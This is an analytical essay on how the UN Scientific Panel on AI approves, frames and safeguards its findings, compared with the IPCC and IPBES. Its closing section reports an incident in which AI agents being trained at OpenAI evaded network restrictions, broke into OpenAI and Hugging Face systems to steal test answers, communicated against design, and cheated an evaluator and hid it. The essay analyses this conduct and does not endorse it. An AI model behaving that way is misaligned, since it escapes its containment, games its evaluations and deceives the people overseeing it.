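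The sentence about the UN platform is harder to classify. The words "one" and "also" leave room for alternatives, and the Panel describes the platform as complementary to existing venues, which include AI summits and the OECD. But it calls those venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc", while it describes a UN platform as continuous and universally inclusive. It mentions none of the platform's drawbacks, though an obvious one would be the long negotiations that Bengio and colleagues list among the downsides of international coordination. Since the Panel is a UN body, it had a particular reason to include the case against a UN venue.

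A defender could read "needed" as part of a conditional claim that if governments want safer chatbots, they need legal incentives. Betz, who wants advisers to hedge their claims, would accept such a statement if the goal were explicit and the evidence showed that nothing else would work. The Panel does state a goal in its passage on agentic AI, where it says that society should not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Many people share this goal, but taken literally it rules out accepting even a very small chance of catastrophe in return for large benefits.

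Some critics think the Panel recommends too little. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity, a risk or a possible solution is political, even when the analysis is presented as balanced. It also faults the Panel for describing the concentration of AI in a few companies without recommending reforms to redistribute control. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, wants the Panel to make the ownership and business model of big technology companies its central finding, and says the Panel's data already support this.

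The data show that a few companies dominate AI. But a reader who concludes that governments should break up that control must also believe that the harm from concentration outweighs any benefits of large companies' size. The Panel could answer part of McNeil's criticism without choosing a policy by setting out several ways to reduce concentration and the drawbacks of each.

### Who appears in the definition of AI

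A panel can also influence policy through its vocabulary. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said the report gives decision-makers a shared scientific language (UN News, 2026). The report defines AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems.

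Salvaggio compares the UN Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and wrote that people design them to operate with varying levels of autonomy. In 2023 it removed both references to human choices. The EU's AI Act restored the word "designed" in 2024, but the UN Panel left it out and did not mention objectives.

Salvaggio thinks the omission affects how the Panel explains harm. For example, the Panel writes that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened this tendency by training models on human feedback, and then released them. A government that thinks chatbots developed the habit by themselves may focus on warning users, while one that knows how companies trained them may also consider regulating the training.

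The main reply is that a definition has to be general enough to cover systems from many developers, including future systems that work differently. Its purpose is to establish what counts as AI, rather than who is responsible for it. A definition of a car need not mention the manufacturer, and courts can still hold manufacturers liable for faulty brakes. Similarly, the AI Act leaves developers out of its definition of AI but gives them duties elsewhere. Avoiding the phrase "human-defined objectives" also makes technical sense, because a model may acquire goals in training that nobody intended. Salvaggio accepts that some vagueness can keep a policy from going out of date, but sees no reason for it to exclude people.

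The rest of the report only partly supports Salvaggio's criticism. The Panel writes that private companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". In a passage on persuasion and manipulation that Salvaggio praises, it also names "design and deployment decisions" as the main drivers of harm. Salvaggio's claim that the people responsible are "effectively absent" is therefore an exaggeration. But the criticism of the sentence about sycophancy is fair, because there the Panel attributes the habit to chatbots and to users' liking for agreement, and does not mention the companies. The Panel could keep its general definition and add that developers trained chatbots on feedback from people who prefer agreement, which would show readers that changing the training is an option.

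## Who approves the wording, and what happens to dissent

The UN Panel's experts could have changed the sentence about sycophancy themselves, because they had full control of their text and needed no government's approval. Climate scientists have less freedom because governments go through the most widely read part of their reports line by line, and a dispute over one chart can last for days.

### How the climate panel approves a report

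The IPCC's members are governments, but scientists write its reports. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report goes through six stages:

1. Experts propose an outline, and governments agree the scope, outline, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts elected by the governments makes the selection.
3. The authors write a first draft, which other experts review.
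4. Governments and experts review a second draft.
5. Governments comment in writing on a short Summary for Policymakers, then meet to approve it line by line with authors present.
6. Governments accept the full chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without negotiating the wording.

Governments therefore influence a report long before the final meeting. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on that meeting, traces their influence back to the election of the bureau and the approval of the outline.

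The authors attend the final meeting to make sure the summary agrees with the chapters. Under the rules, the lead authors in charge of each chapter "should be consulted" about consistency, but they have no explicit veto.

Authors do refuse changes that the chapters don't support. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, the United States wanted to add that gases other than carbon dioxide made up about 25% of cumulative emissions since 1970. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), an author objected that researchers had not calculated cumulative totals for these gases to the same degree. The approved summary instead gives these gases' share of each year's emissions.

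In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired another IPCC working group, compared the process to a pair of valves. Scientists, he said, can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only move them out. The American request shows that governments can also get something added if the authors have evidence for it. But Field was right about removals, because a summary can agree with the chapters and still omit their most awkward finding.

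### The Berlin meeting of 2014

At the Berlin meeting, 107 governments gathered to approve the summary from Working Group III, which covers ways to limit climate change. Charts in the draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. According to the Center for American Progress, one chart showed that emissions had risen steeply between 2000 and 2010 in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China and Brazil.

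The authors said that income did more to determine a country's emissions than any other indicator they had assessed. They also thought that simply dividing countries into developed and developing would hide the poorest ones, whose emissions were still low.

Several developing countries objected because they feared that negotiators working on a new climate treaty would use the charts to shift responsibility onto countries that had only recently become richer, and away from those that had been polluting for much longer. A review comment published by the IPCC also pointed out a technical problem. Countries change groups as their incomes change, which makes the groups hard to compare over time.

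After three days of argument, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from everything except a footnote on methods, but this failed too. The governments then deleted the three income charts, a chart of emissions by region, and the related text. They also deleted two references to the chapters that contained the evidence, which made it harder for readers of the summary to find what was missing.

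The section on international cooperation lost even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on it, wrote to the working group's co-chairs to complain. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) reports that governments removed almost 75% of the text in a closed meeting that began at about 11 p.m. Several delegates were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, so they were approving an assessment of their own work, which Stavins called "an irreconcilable conflict of interest". Because the IPCC works by consensus, one country could hold up the process until the others satisfied it.

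Governments did not get every change they wanted. Saudi Arabia proposed removing "fossil fuels" from a sentence about the causes of recent emissions growth. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, warned delegates that newspapers would report that a few countries had suppressed a finding. The final version of the sentence still mentions fossil fuels, attributing about 78% of the growth in emissions since 1970 to burning them and to industrial processes.

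Stavins thought the problem was structural, and that the IPCC should stop asking governments to unanimously approve text about their own negotiations. The co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that the authors had agreed to the approved text, and that the full chapters still contained the deleted findings. David Victor, a lead author, told National Geographic (2014) that "in an ideal world" diplomats and scientists would be more firmly separated.

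In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), an announcement from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK), co-chair Edenhofer blamed the problem on the way facts and values are entangled. He did not think that new procedures would solve it. The income charts support his view. Every number in them could be correct, but grouping countries by present income draws attention to who is growing now, while grouping them by past emissions draws attention to who caused the problem. Edenhofer was defending a process he had helped to run, and his explanation does not excuse the deletion of the references, because governments that disliked the grouping could still have told readers where to find it.

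### The biodiversity platform

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) closely resembles the IPCC. Its member governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A plenary of all members also sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest and for preparing and approving reports.

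An IPBES assessment takes about three years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, compared with six to seven years for an IPCC cycle. Government approval therefore does not have to take as long as it does at the IPCC, where governments have argued about the timetable itself. In late 2025, some wanted the next reports in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to review them before approval. They again failed to agree, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

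### Who has the last word on the AI reports

Governments have a much smaller role in the International AI Safety Report. Countries and international organisations nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on a draft. In the 2026 edition, the panel provided "technical feedback only". The writers jointly had full discretion over the content, including which comments to use, and Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for it.

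Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. British and Indian ministers also wrote forewords. The United States is not on the list, although it is home to many of the companies whose models the report discusses. The list gives no reason, so the absence is not evidence that the American government refused to take part. Nominating an expert does not commit a government to the findings. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported it.

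The UN Panel's members also had full discretion over their Preliminary Report. It represents "a broad consensus", and no member "is expected to endorse every single point". The members describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", by which they presumably mean "not unanimous".

This arrangement prevents one member from blocking a sentence that the others support, and it lets 40 people from rival countries and different disciplines sign a report without pretending to agree about everything. But "broad" might mean that 39 members agreed or that 25 did. The disclaimer does not identify the disputed points, so a minister who reads that agentic AI "demands action" cannot tell whether all 40 experts think so.

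The four bodies compare as follows:

| Body | What governments do | Who has the last word | Time between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Agree the outline, review drafts, approve the summary | Governments, in consultation with the authors | Six to seven years |
| IPBES | Help to choose the questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Governments, for the summary | About three years |
| International AI Safety Report | Nominate advisers who comment on a draft | The writers and the chair | About one year |
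| UN Panel | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | The members | One year |

### What government approval is worth

Once its delegates have approved a finding, a government cannot easily disown it or call it biased at the next round of climate talks. The IPCC (2024) therefore presents government endorsement as a source of its reports' authority, and says the line-by-line discussion also makes the summaries clearer.

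Governments that approve a summary accept its description of the world but do not promise to act on it. According to the summary they approved in Berlin, emissions grew by an average of 2.2% a year between 2000 and 2010, up from 1.3% a year over the previous three decades, despite a growing number of climate policies.

No government has accepted even that much in the AI reports. If the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that people lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous AI systems, a government can reply that this is the opinion of 40 individuals. But governments could not delete that warning, or the panel's estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. In a line-by-line session, either country might have objected to this comparison, much as other countries objected to the income charts.

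The danger may be smaller than the Berlin session suggests. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin found the discussions there more political than those of the other two working groups, because Working Group III assesses policies. A panel that reported only on what AI systems can do might get its wording approved more easily. But the AI reports also cover regulation, open-weight models and the concentration of power in a few companies, and governments have strong interests in all of these.

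Speed is the other argument for leaving approval to experts. An AI report that took six years and came out in December 2026 would have begun about two years before the release of ChatGPT. Most of an IPCC cycle goes into planning, writing and review, and the approval meeting lasts only about a week. But the rules normally require at least 22 weeks of review: six for the expert review, eight for the joint review and eight for governments' final comments. The UN Panel had about three months between its first meeting and its report. It could fit 22 weeks of review into a yearly cycle only if its members finished their draft by about the middle of the year and made few changes afterwards.

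### Confidence levels and minority views

The IPCC has a standard vocabulary for uncertainty. Authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", depending on the strength of the evidence and how far studies agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a second scale that runs from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

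Delegates negotiate over these labels too. The Berlin draft stated with high confidence that more than half of carbon dioxide emissions since 1750 had occurred in the last 40 years, and gave the amounts. China objected that estimates of emissions from forestry and land use were very uncertain. The final text keeps "high confidence" but leaves out the amounts and changes "more than half" to "about half". Betz recommends this kind of hedging.

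The executive summaries of the AI reports are less exact. Bengio and colleagues call both a slowdown and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress by 2030 "plausible", without giving a probability for either. The UN Panel's summary uses "may", "could" and "likely" with no scale to define them. The experts may have had no sound basis for a number, but a common scale would still show readers whether by "may" they meant a remote possibility or something quite probable.

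A rating of "medium confidence" can mean that every author thinks the evidence is mediocre, and it does not show whether a minority thinks the finding is wrong. The IPCC therefore asks its authors to describe competing views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. Once a report is finished, it also publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Authors who are still unhappy can publicly withdraw their support. Some did so in the 1990s after changes to how a summary described research that put different economic values on human lives in different countries.

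The UN Panel's mandate likewise includes documenting scientific disagreements. Its report lists several questions the Panel cannot yet answer with confidence, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, and explains that forecasts differ because researchers make different assumptions. These are gaps and disputes in published research, and they do not show where the Panel's own members disagreed.

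*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between summarising evidence and forming a consensus. Bommasani, who was in the writing group for the 2026 AI Safety Report, thinks that the report summarises evidence well and should leave forming a consensus to others. The paper, which predates the UN Panel, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise debates to find out what researchers agree on. That would involve many more scientists than a panel of 40, but many attendees work for AI companies, which Bommasani acknowledges as a possible source of pressure.

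### A council that can add footnotes

Before the General Assembly created the UN Panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise between government approval and expert control. The General Assembly would elect 40 countries to an advisory council. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no direct ties to governments or industry, would write an annual report that included all credible positions on each issue.

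The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any country on the council could record its dissent in a footnote. The council would then approve the report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that countries can attach to parts of a treaty.

If all 40 countries voted, an amendment would need 27 votes. Under this rule, a few governments could not have removed the income charts in Berlin, but they could have added a footnote explaining why they thought the grouping was unfair. Readers would then have seen both the charts and the objection.

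The same rule would also let 27 members of the proposed council overrule the experts on any sentence, whereas IPCC authors can usually stop governments from adding a claim that the chapters do not support. Fourteen members could block the whole report. Governments might also use footnotes to cast doubt on well-supported findings, since they would lose little by adding one. The proposal would be safer if factual changes needed the experts' consent and the experts could print a reply beside each footnote.

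The General Assembly did not give the UN Panel a council of this kind. A government that disputes a finding can ignore the report or criticise it elsewhere, but it has no formal way to record its reasons next to the finding, where readers could compare them with the evidence.

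## Keeping the UN Panel apart from the Global Dialogue

Governments that dispute the UN Panel's findings can argue about policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The General Assembly created both the Panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Panel's 40 experts assess the evidence, and participants in the Dialogue discuss what to do about it. Bengio called this "a clean separation between the scientific part and the policy part" at the launch of the Panel's first report, according to a United Nations transcript.

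### What resolution 79/325 allows

The first three of the twelve paragraphs in the UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), deal with the Panel. The Panel may publish one summary report a year and shorter thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. Its task is to synthesise and analyse existing research, so it has no mandate to test AI models itself. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and they may consult outside experts informally.

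The resolution's next five paragraphs deal with the Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its participants may "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" on seven subjects, ranging from safe AI systems to open-source models. They cannot adopt rules. For each Dialogue, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

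The Panel must present its annual report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". Governments can therefore comment on the Panel's work but cannot change it. In September 2027 the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, and may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. This gives Panel members some reason not to offend governments.

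The resolution's preamble restricts both bodies to non-military AI, a limit that has proved hard to keep. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a reporter asked about the use of AI in Gaza, and Guterres said he hoped the Panel would clarify how armies were using the technology. Russia later reminded the Panel to keep to civilian matters. Bengio replied that its report left out military applications but covered cyberattacks, which criminals and terrorists can also launch. Armies can still learn from findings about how well AI models break into computer networks, so the exclusion limits what the Panel studies more than how its work is used.

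### What changed in the drafts

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution. A March 2025 draft asked the Panel for "timely and responsive outputs, including one annual report", as quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). Later drafts reduced these outputs to the annual report and its thematic briefs.

The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, already contained the formula "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The formula stayed the same in the United Nations' third revision, the United Nations' fourth revision and the final text. Negotiators changed the rules on who could join the Panel and what governments would do after the Dialogues:

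| Subject | Second revision | Third revision | Fourth revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates encouraged to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts | Disclosure compulsory, without those adjectives | Same as third | Same as third |
| Nominations by governments | "Due consideration" | "Due consideration" | No mention | "Due consideration" |
| Limit on members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
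| Briefings to the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Political result | A chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact | A resolution on AI governance | A negotiated declaration that companies and others could endorse | "Common understandings" among governments |

The third revision also barred UN employees from the Panel, required donations to be public, and added "evidence-based" before "scientific assessments". It strengthened the rule on conflicts of interest by requiring candidates to disclose their interests, but weakened it by removing the word "perceived". An expert who works for an AI company may be impartial and still appear to have a conflict. The final text covers interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", which leaves candidates some room to decide what counts.

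Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the main dispute in an account for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted governments to have a bigger say in nominations and a loose link to the Panel through which they could guide its administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from technology companies.

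The drafts do not record who asked for each change, but the final text gave each side something. It restored government nominations, as developing countries wanted, and set up no committee of governments to supervise the Panel. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

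The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules for the Panel's work, and Oweke calls the resolution "vague". Member governments set such rules at the IPCC and IPBES, but the UN Panel's members had to devise their own. At a meeting in Madrid in April 2026, they agreed that each member would read the finished report and could have an objection printed at the end. Bengio later told the General Assembly that nobody had used this right. Members had apparently settled their disagreements earlier, or left out claims that too few of them supported.

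The last two changes each weakened the political result, first from a resolution to a declaration and then to common understandings. Under the final text, the diplomats who seek these understandings are to consider summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from "other stakeholders". The text does not mention the Panel's report at this point, so the separation that keeps diplomats from editing the science also lets them ignore it.

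### Appointments, the American objection and the secretariat

An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General Guterres then sent the General Assembly a list of exactly 40 names. So UN officials did most of the choosing, although they had to consider governments' nominations and balance the list by region and gender.

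The Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026. According to a United Nations press release, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the initiative but worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

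The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the Panel went well beyond the UN's authority and expertise. She added that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The United States had let the resolution pass by consensus six months earlier, though it demanded a vote on another text that day.

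Lovelace's objection is weak as a criticism of the Panel alone, because the Panel cannot dictate anything. It is stronger against the whole arrangement, because the Panel reports to a forum on AI governance, and the common understandings that governments seek there could be a first step towards UN rules. A government that opposes such rules has a reason to oppose the body that will supply evidence for them. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the Panel, as do two Chinese experts.

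Where to place the secretariat, the staff who support the Panel, was also contentious. UN agencies compete for money and mandates, and Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the job to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy work. They preferred a working group drawn from many agencies. Guterres put the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, in charge of coordination. Gill works with that office, and ITU and UNESCO also provide staff.

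The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel states that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. But the secretariat may give "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it, although Oweke says governments had only administrative and logistical support in mind. A staff member who summarises research for busy experts can influence what they read without directing their work.

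ITU, one of the agencies helping to staff the UN Panel's independent assessment of the AI industry, was also working with the industry's leaders. In July 2026 it convened a commission on AI that included the heads of several technology companies, Common Dreams reported. One co-chair was Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Salesforce's chief scientist is a member of the Panel. The commission is separate from the Panel, and this overlap is not evidence that either influenced the other.

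### From the June briefing to Geneva

On 19 June 2026, twelve days before the Panel's Preliminary Report came out, the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly. Several governments asked for the kind of advice the resolution rules out. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). China also wanted practical recommendations. India supported the group's statement but warned the Panel against "policy prescription", and Switzerland said that political recommendations were not the Panel's job.

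The countries asking for recommendations had a good reason. Uganda's delegate pointed out that developing countries lack the scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. A government without its own AI institute to work out what a finding means for its policy may get little from a report that presents only evidence. Policy pathways like those Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose could meet part of this need, if they showed what each policy would require of a poor country.

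The European Union asked how the Panel would tell governments that its findings "clearly point towards a needed governance response" without exceeding its mandate. Bengio answered that the Panel made no recommendations, because making them would quickly politicise it. Ressa agreed that policy was the governments' job, but then said, according to the transcript, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". The transcript was produced by software and may contain an error here. Earlier in the meeting, however, Ressa had said that "the window to act is open" and that the Panel was asking governments to act.

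Guterres introduced the report in New York on 1 July. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), his message to governments was "Do not wait". He based it on a "single lesson", that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have. He was taking a side in the evidence dilemma, which is reasonable for a Secretary-General, who holds a political office. But reporters heard his advice before the findings, just as readers of the DeepSeek evaluation saw Lutnick's statement first. Guterres then left the co-chairs to take questions alone, out of respect for the Panel's independence.

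Reporters kept asking what governments should do. One asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to check AI models before release. Ressa replied that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where governments would meet for the first Dialogue. But the General Assembly gave the Dialogue no power to prescribe anything, so governments could only discuss the question there.

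A reporter from AFP objected that the IPCC had spent years explaining climate science without telling governments what to do, and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that scientists could still campaign for policies outside the Panel, as both co-chairs do, and that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences. He cited the disputes over the IPCC's summaries as one example.

This defence works if the public can tell when a co-chair is speaking for the Panel. At the same press conference, Ressa described the call to regulate AI systems rather than moderate content as the report's "strongest directional claim". A government that disagrees with that claim would probably see it as a recommendation.

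Diplomats from Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. UN News described its subject as how to regulate a technology changing faster than the rules. Delegations had five days beforehand to read the Panel's report, which was very little time for a small foreign ministry to get expert advice and agree a position.

In their summary, published in September, the Dialogue's co-chairs wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The summary does not commit any government to anything, because it records a discussion, not the result of a negotiation. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the Panel's first thematic brief, on loss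 of control, which the Panel released also in September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

### The second Dialogue

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job than their predecessors because they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact that September.

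In Geneva, a government could ignore any Panel finding it disliked. If governments have to agree on a text, each finding may help one side or the other, so delegates will have more reason to press the Panel for wording that suits them. This pressure could come early, because the Panel plans to publish its first full annual report in 2027 and must present it at a Dialogue.

The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, wants the new co-chairs to use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations. This would give the evidence a role that the resolution does not guarantee, but also give the Panel more influence over the diplomats' agenda, since a risk the experts devote a chapter to is more likely to become a "priority area" than one they leave out.

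At the June briefing, South Korea's delegate asked the Panel to establish where there is a case for global governance of AI and to advise on the proper role of the Dialogue. The Panel can report which AI risks cross borders and how well existing agreements work. Whether those facts justify global rules is for the Dialogue to decide, because the answer depends on how much national control a country is willing to give up.

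### The dispute over independence

Keeping diplomats away from the drafting does not protect the Panel from companies. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists experts who lead research or laboratories at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank, and several have founded technology businesses.

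Panel members who work at AI companies know things about building and testing models that academics may not, and the other members can outvote them. But even without instructions, employees know which findings would displease their employer. Oweke also notes that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. Nobody has shown that any of the four members altered a finding to suit an employer.

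At the June briefing, the EU asked how the Panel kept members' employers out of its internal discussions. Ressa listed ongoing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents. Ressa said members were "very transparent" about concerns over undue influence, but "among the panel". Outsiders therefore have to trust the members to check one another for undue influence.

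A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that this was not enough. They point out that the report names the Panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not give the amounts or any conditions, separate money from other forms of help, or include declarations of members' interests. They stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

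The missing amounts are hard to reconcile with the resolution, which calls for "voluntary contributions that are made public in the interest of full transparency". Naming the donors meets part of that requirement, but readers need the amounts to tell whether the Panel could manage without any one donor. The Panel needs donations because the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments for money for more meetings like the one in Madrid.

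Tucker and colleagues also doubt that the evidence is independent. The Panel warns that AI developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies heavily on developers' data for its claims about what those systems can do. This is partly unavoidable, because companies often control access to their models. The Panel could still tell readers which figures came from developers and whether anyone else had checked them.

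Their concern about governments is less well founded. They say it is unclear whether states can filter the Panel's reports the way they filter the IPCC's summaries, but resolution 79/325 gives governments no power to approve the reports.

Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote the article, belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. The article appeared in Tech Policy Press, which has received money from the Omidyar Network. Dignum and the publisher disclosed these facts below the article, so readers can take them into account.

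In September 2026, the British news outlet Byline Times published a more serious allegation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. No published UN statement appears to confirm this. The headline also leaves open whether the UN admitted that an interest had affected the Panel's work or only that some members had interests to declare, which the resolution expects. Without corroboration, the report is a reason to ask for the declarations but does not establish wrongdoing by the Panel.

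### How other bodies handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues compare the Panel with three other international bodies that use scientific experts:

| Body | What happens to experts' declarations | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | It publishes individual forms in a searchable database | Each expert's declared interests |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | It discloses members' interests before meetings and reports | Interests relevant to that work |
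| IPCC | A standing committee reviews confidential forms | That a review procedure exists |
| UN Panel | Members must disclose interests when nominated and throughout their term | That a duty to disclose exists |

The IPCC's method shows that a body can manage conflicts of interest without publishing private details if someone other than the expert reviews the form. Resolution 79/325 does not specify who should review the Panel members' forms or what should happen if a conflict is found. For example, it leaves open whether a member who works for an AI company must stay out of a discussion of that company's models or only mention the connection.

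Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency's approach because the Panel itself warns about the concentration of power in a few companies. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must withdraw. Some experts may refuse to serve if their finances are made public, and critics may treat every declared interest as proof of bias. But without publication, the public cannot tell a harmless connection from a serious one, and an allegation like the one in Byline Times is hard to confirm or refute.

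Three other proposals would have the Panel itself publish its method for reaching conclusions, document its deliberations and show where members disagree. The last proposal is for donors to pay into a common fund, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular report, and for a firewall to separate the Panel's scientific work from its secretariat. Under the proposals, the member states and the UN Secretariat, rather than the Panel, would be responsible for the changes to funding and staffing and for the publication of declarations. The General Assembly could make these changes in September 2027, when it may decide whether to keep the Panel.

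## The UN Panel's brief on the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

Until the General Assembly makes such changes, outsiders have to judge the Panel mainly by what it publishes. Its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), interprets a single event, a break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing. About two weeks later, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argued that the Panel had misread the event.

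Between May and July 2026, the agents got past restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. They were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Agents communicated with one another even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. According to the Panel, they also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

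### Six choices in the brief

The Panel may choose the subjects of its briefs, and it considers this incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one way people could lose control of AI. In the press release, Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people want), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

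The three conditions are very general, so the incident is less of a successful prediction than this makes it sound. A burglary also takes a motive, the means and an opportunity, and an investigator could find all three after almost any damage by an AI agent. The incident supports the narrower conclusion that agents at a leading company can break into another company's systems without a person directing each step, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

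Under the Panel's definition, people lose control of an autonomous system when they can no longer dependably direct, constrain or stop it. If they must lose all three abilities, the incident does not qualify, because people did stop the agents. If losing one is enough, it may qualify, because for a time nobody constrained them. But a company that could have restrained its agents and neglected to was careless, which is different from being unable to restrain them. The Panel avoids this difficulty by treating the incident as a warning and keeping it separate from possible future developments.

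In a note that Tucker and colleagues quote, the experts explain that the words they use to describe the agents' actions, such as "goal", "cheat" and "try", are "shorthand for observable, goal-directed behavior" and do not imply humanlike minds. They attribute the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", which brings in the people Salvaggio had found missing from the Panel's definition of AI. However, "cheat" is a thick concept, one that both describes and condemns, and explaining that it does not imply a humanlike mind does not remove the condemnation.

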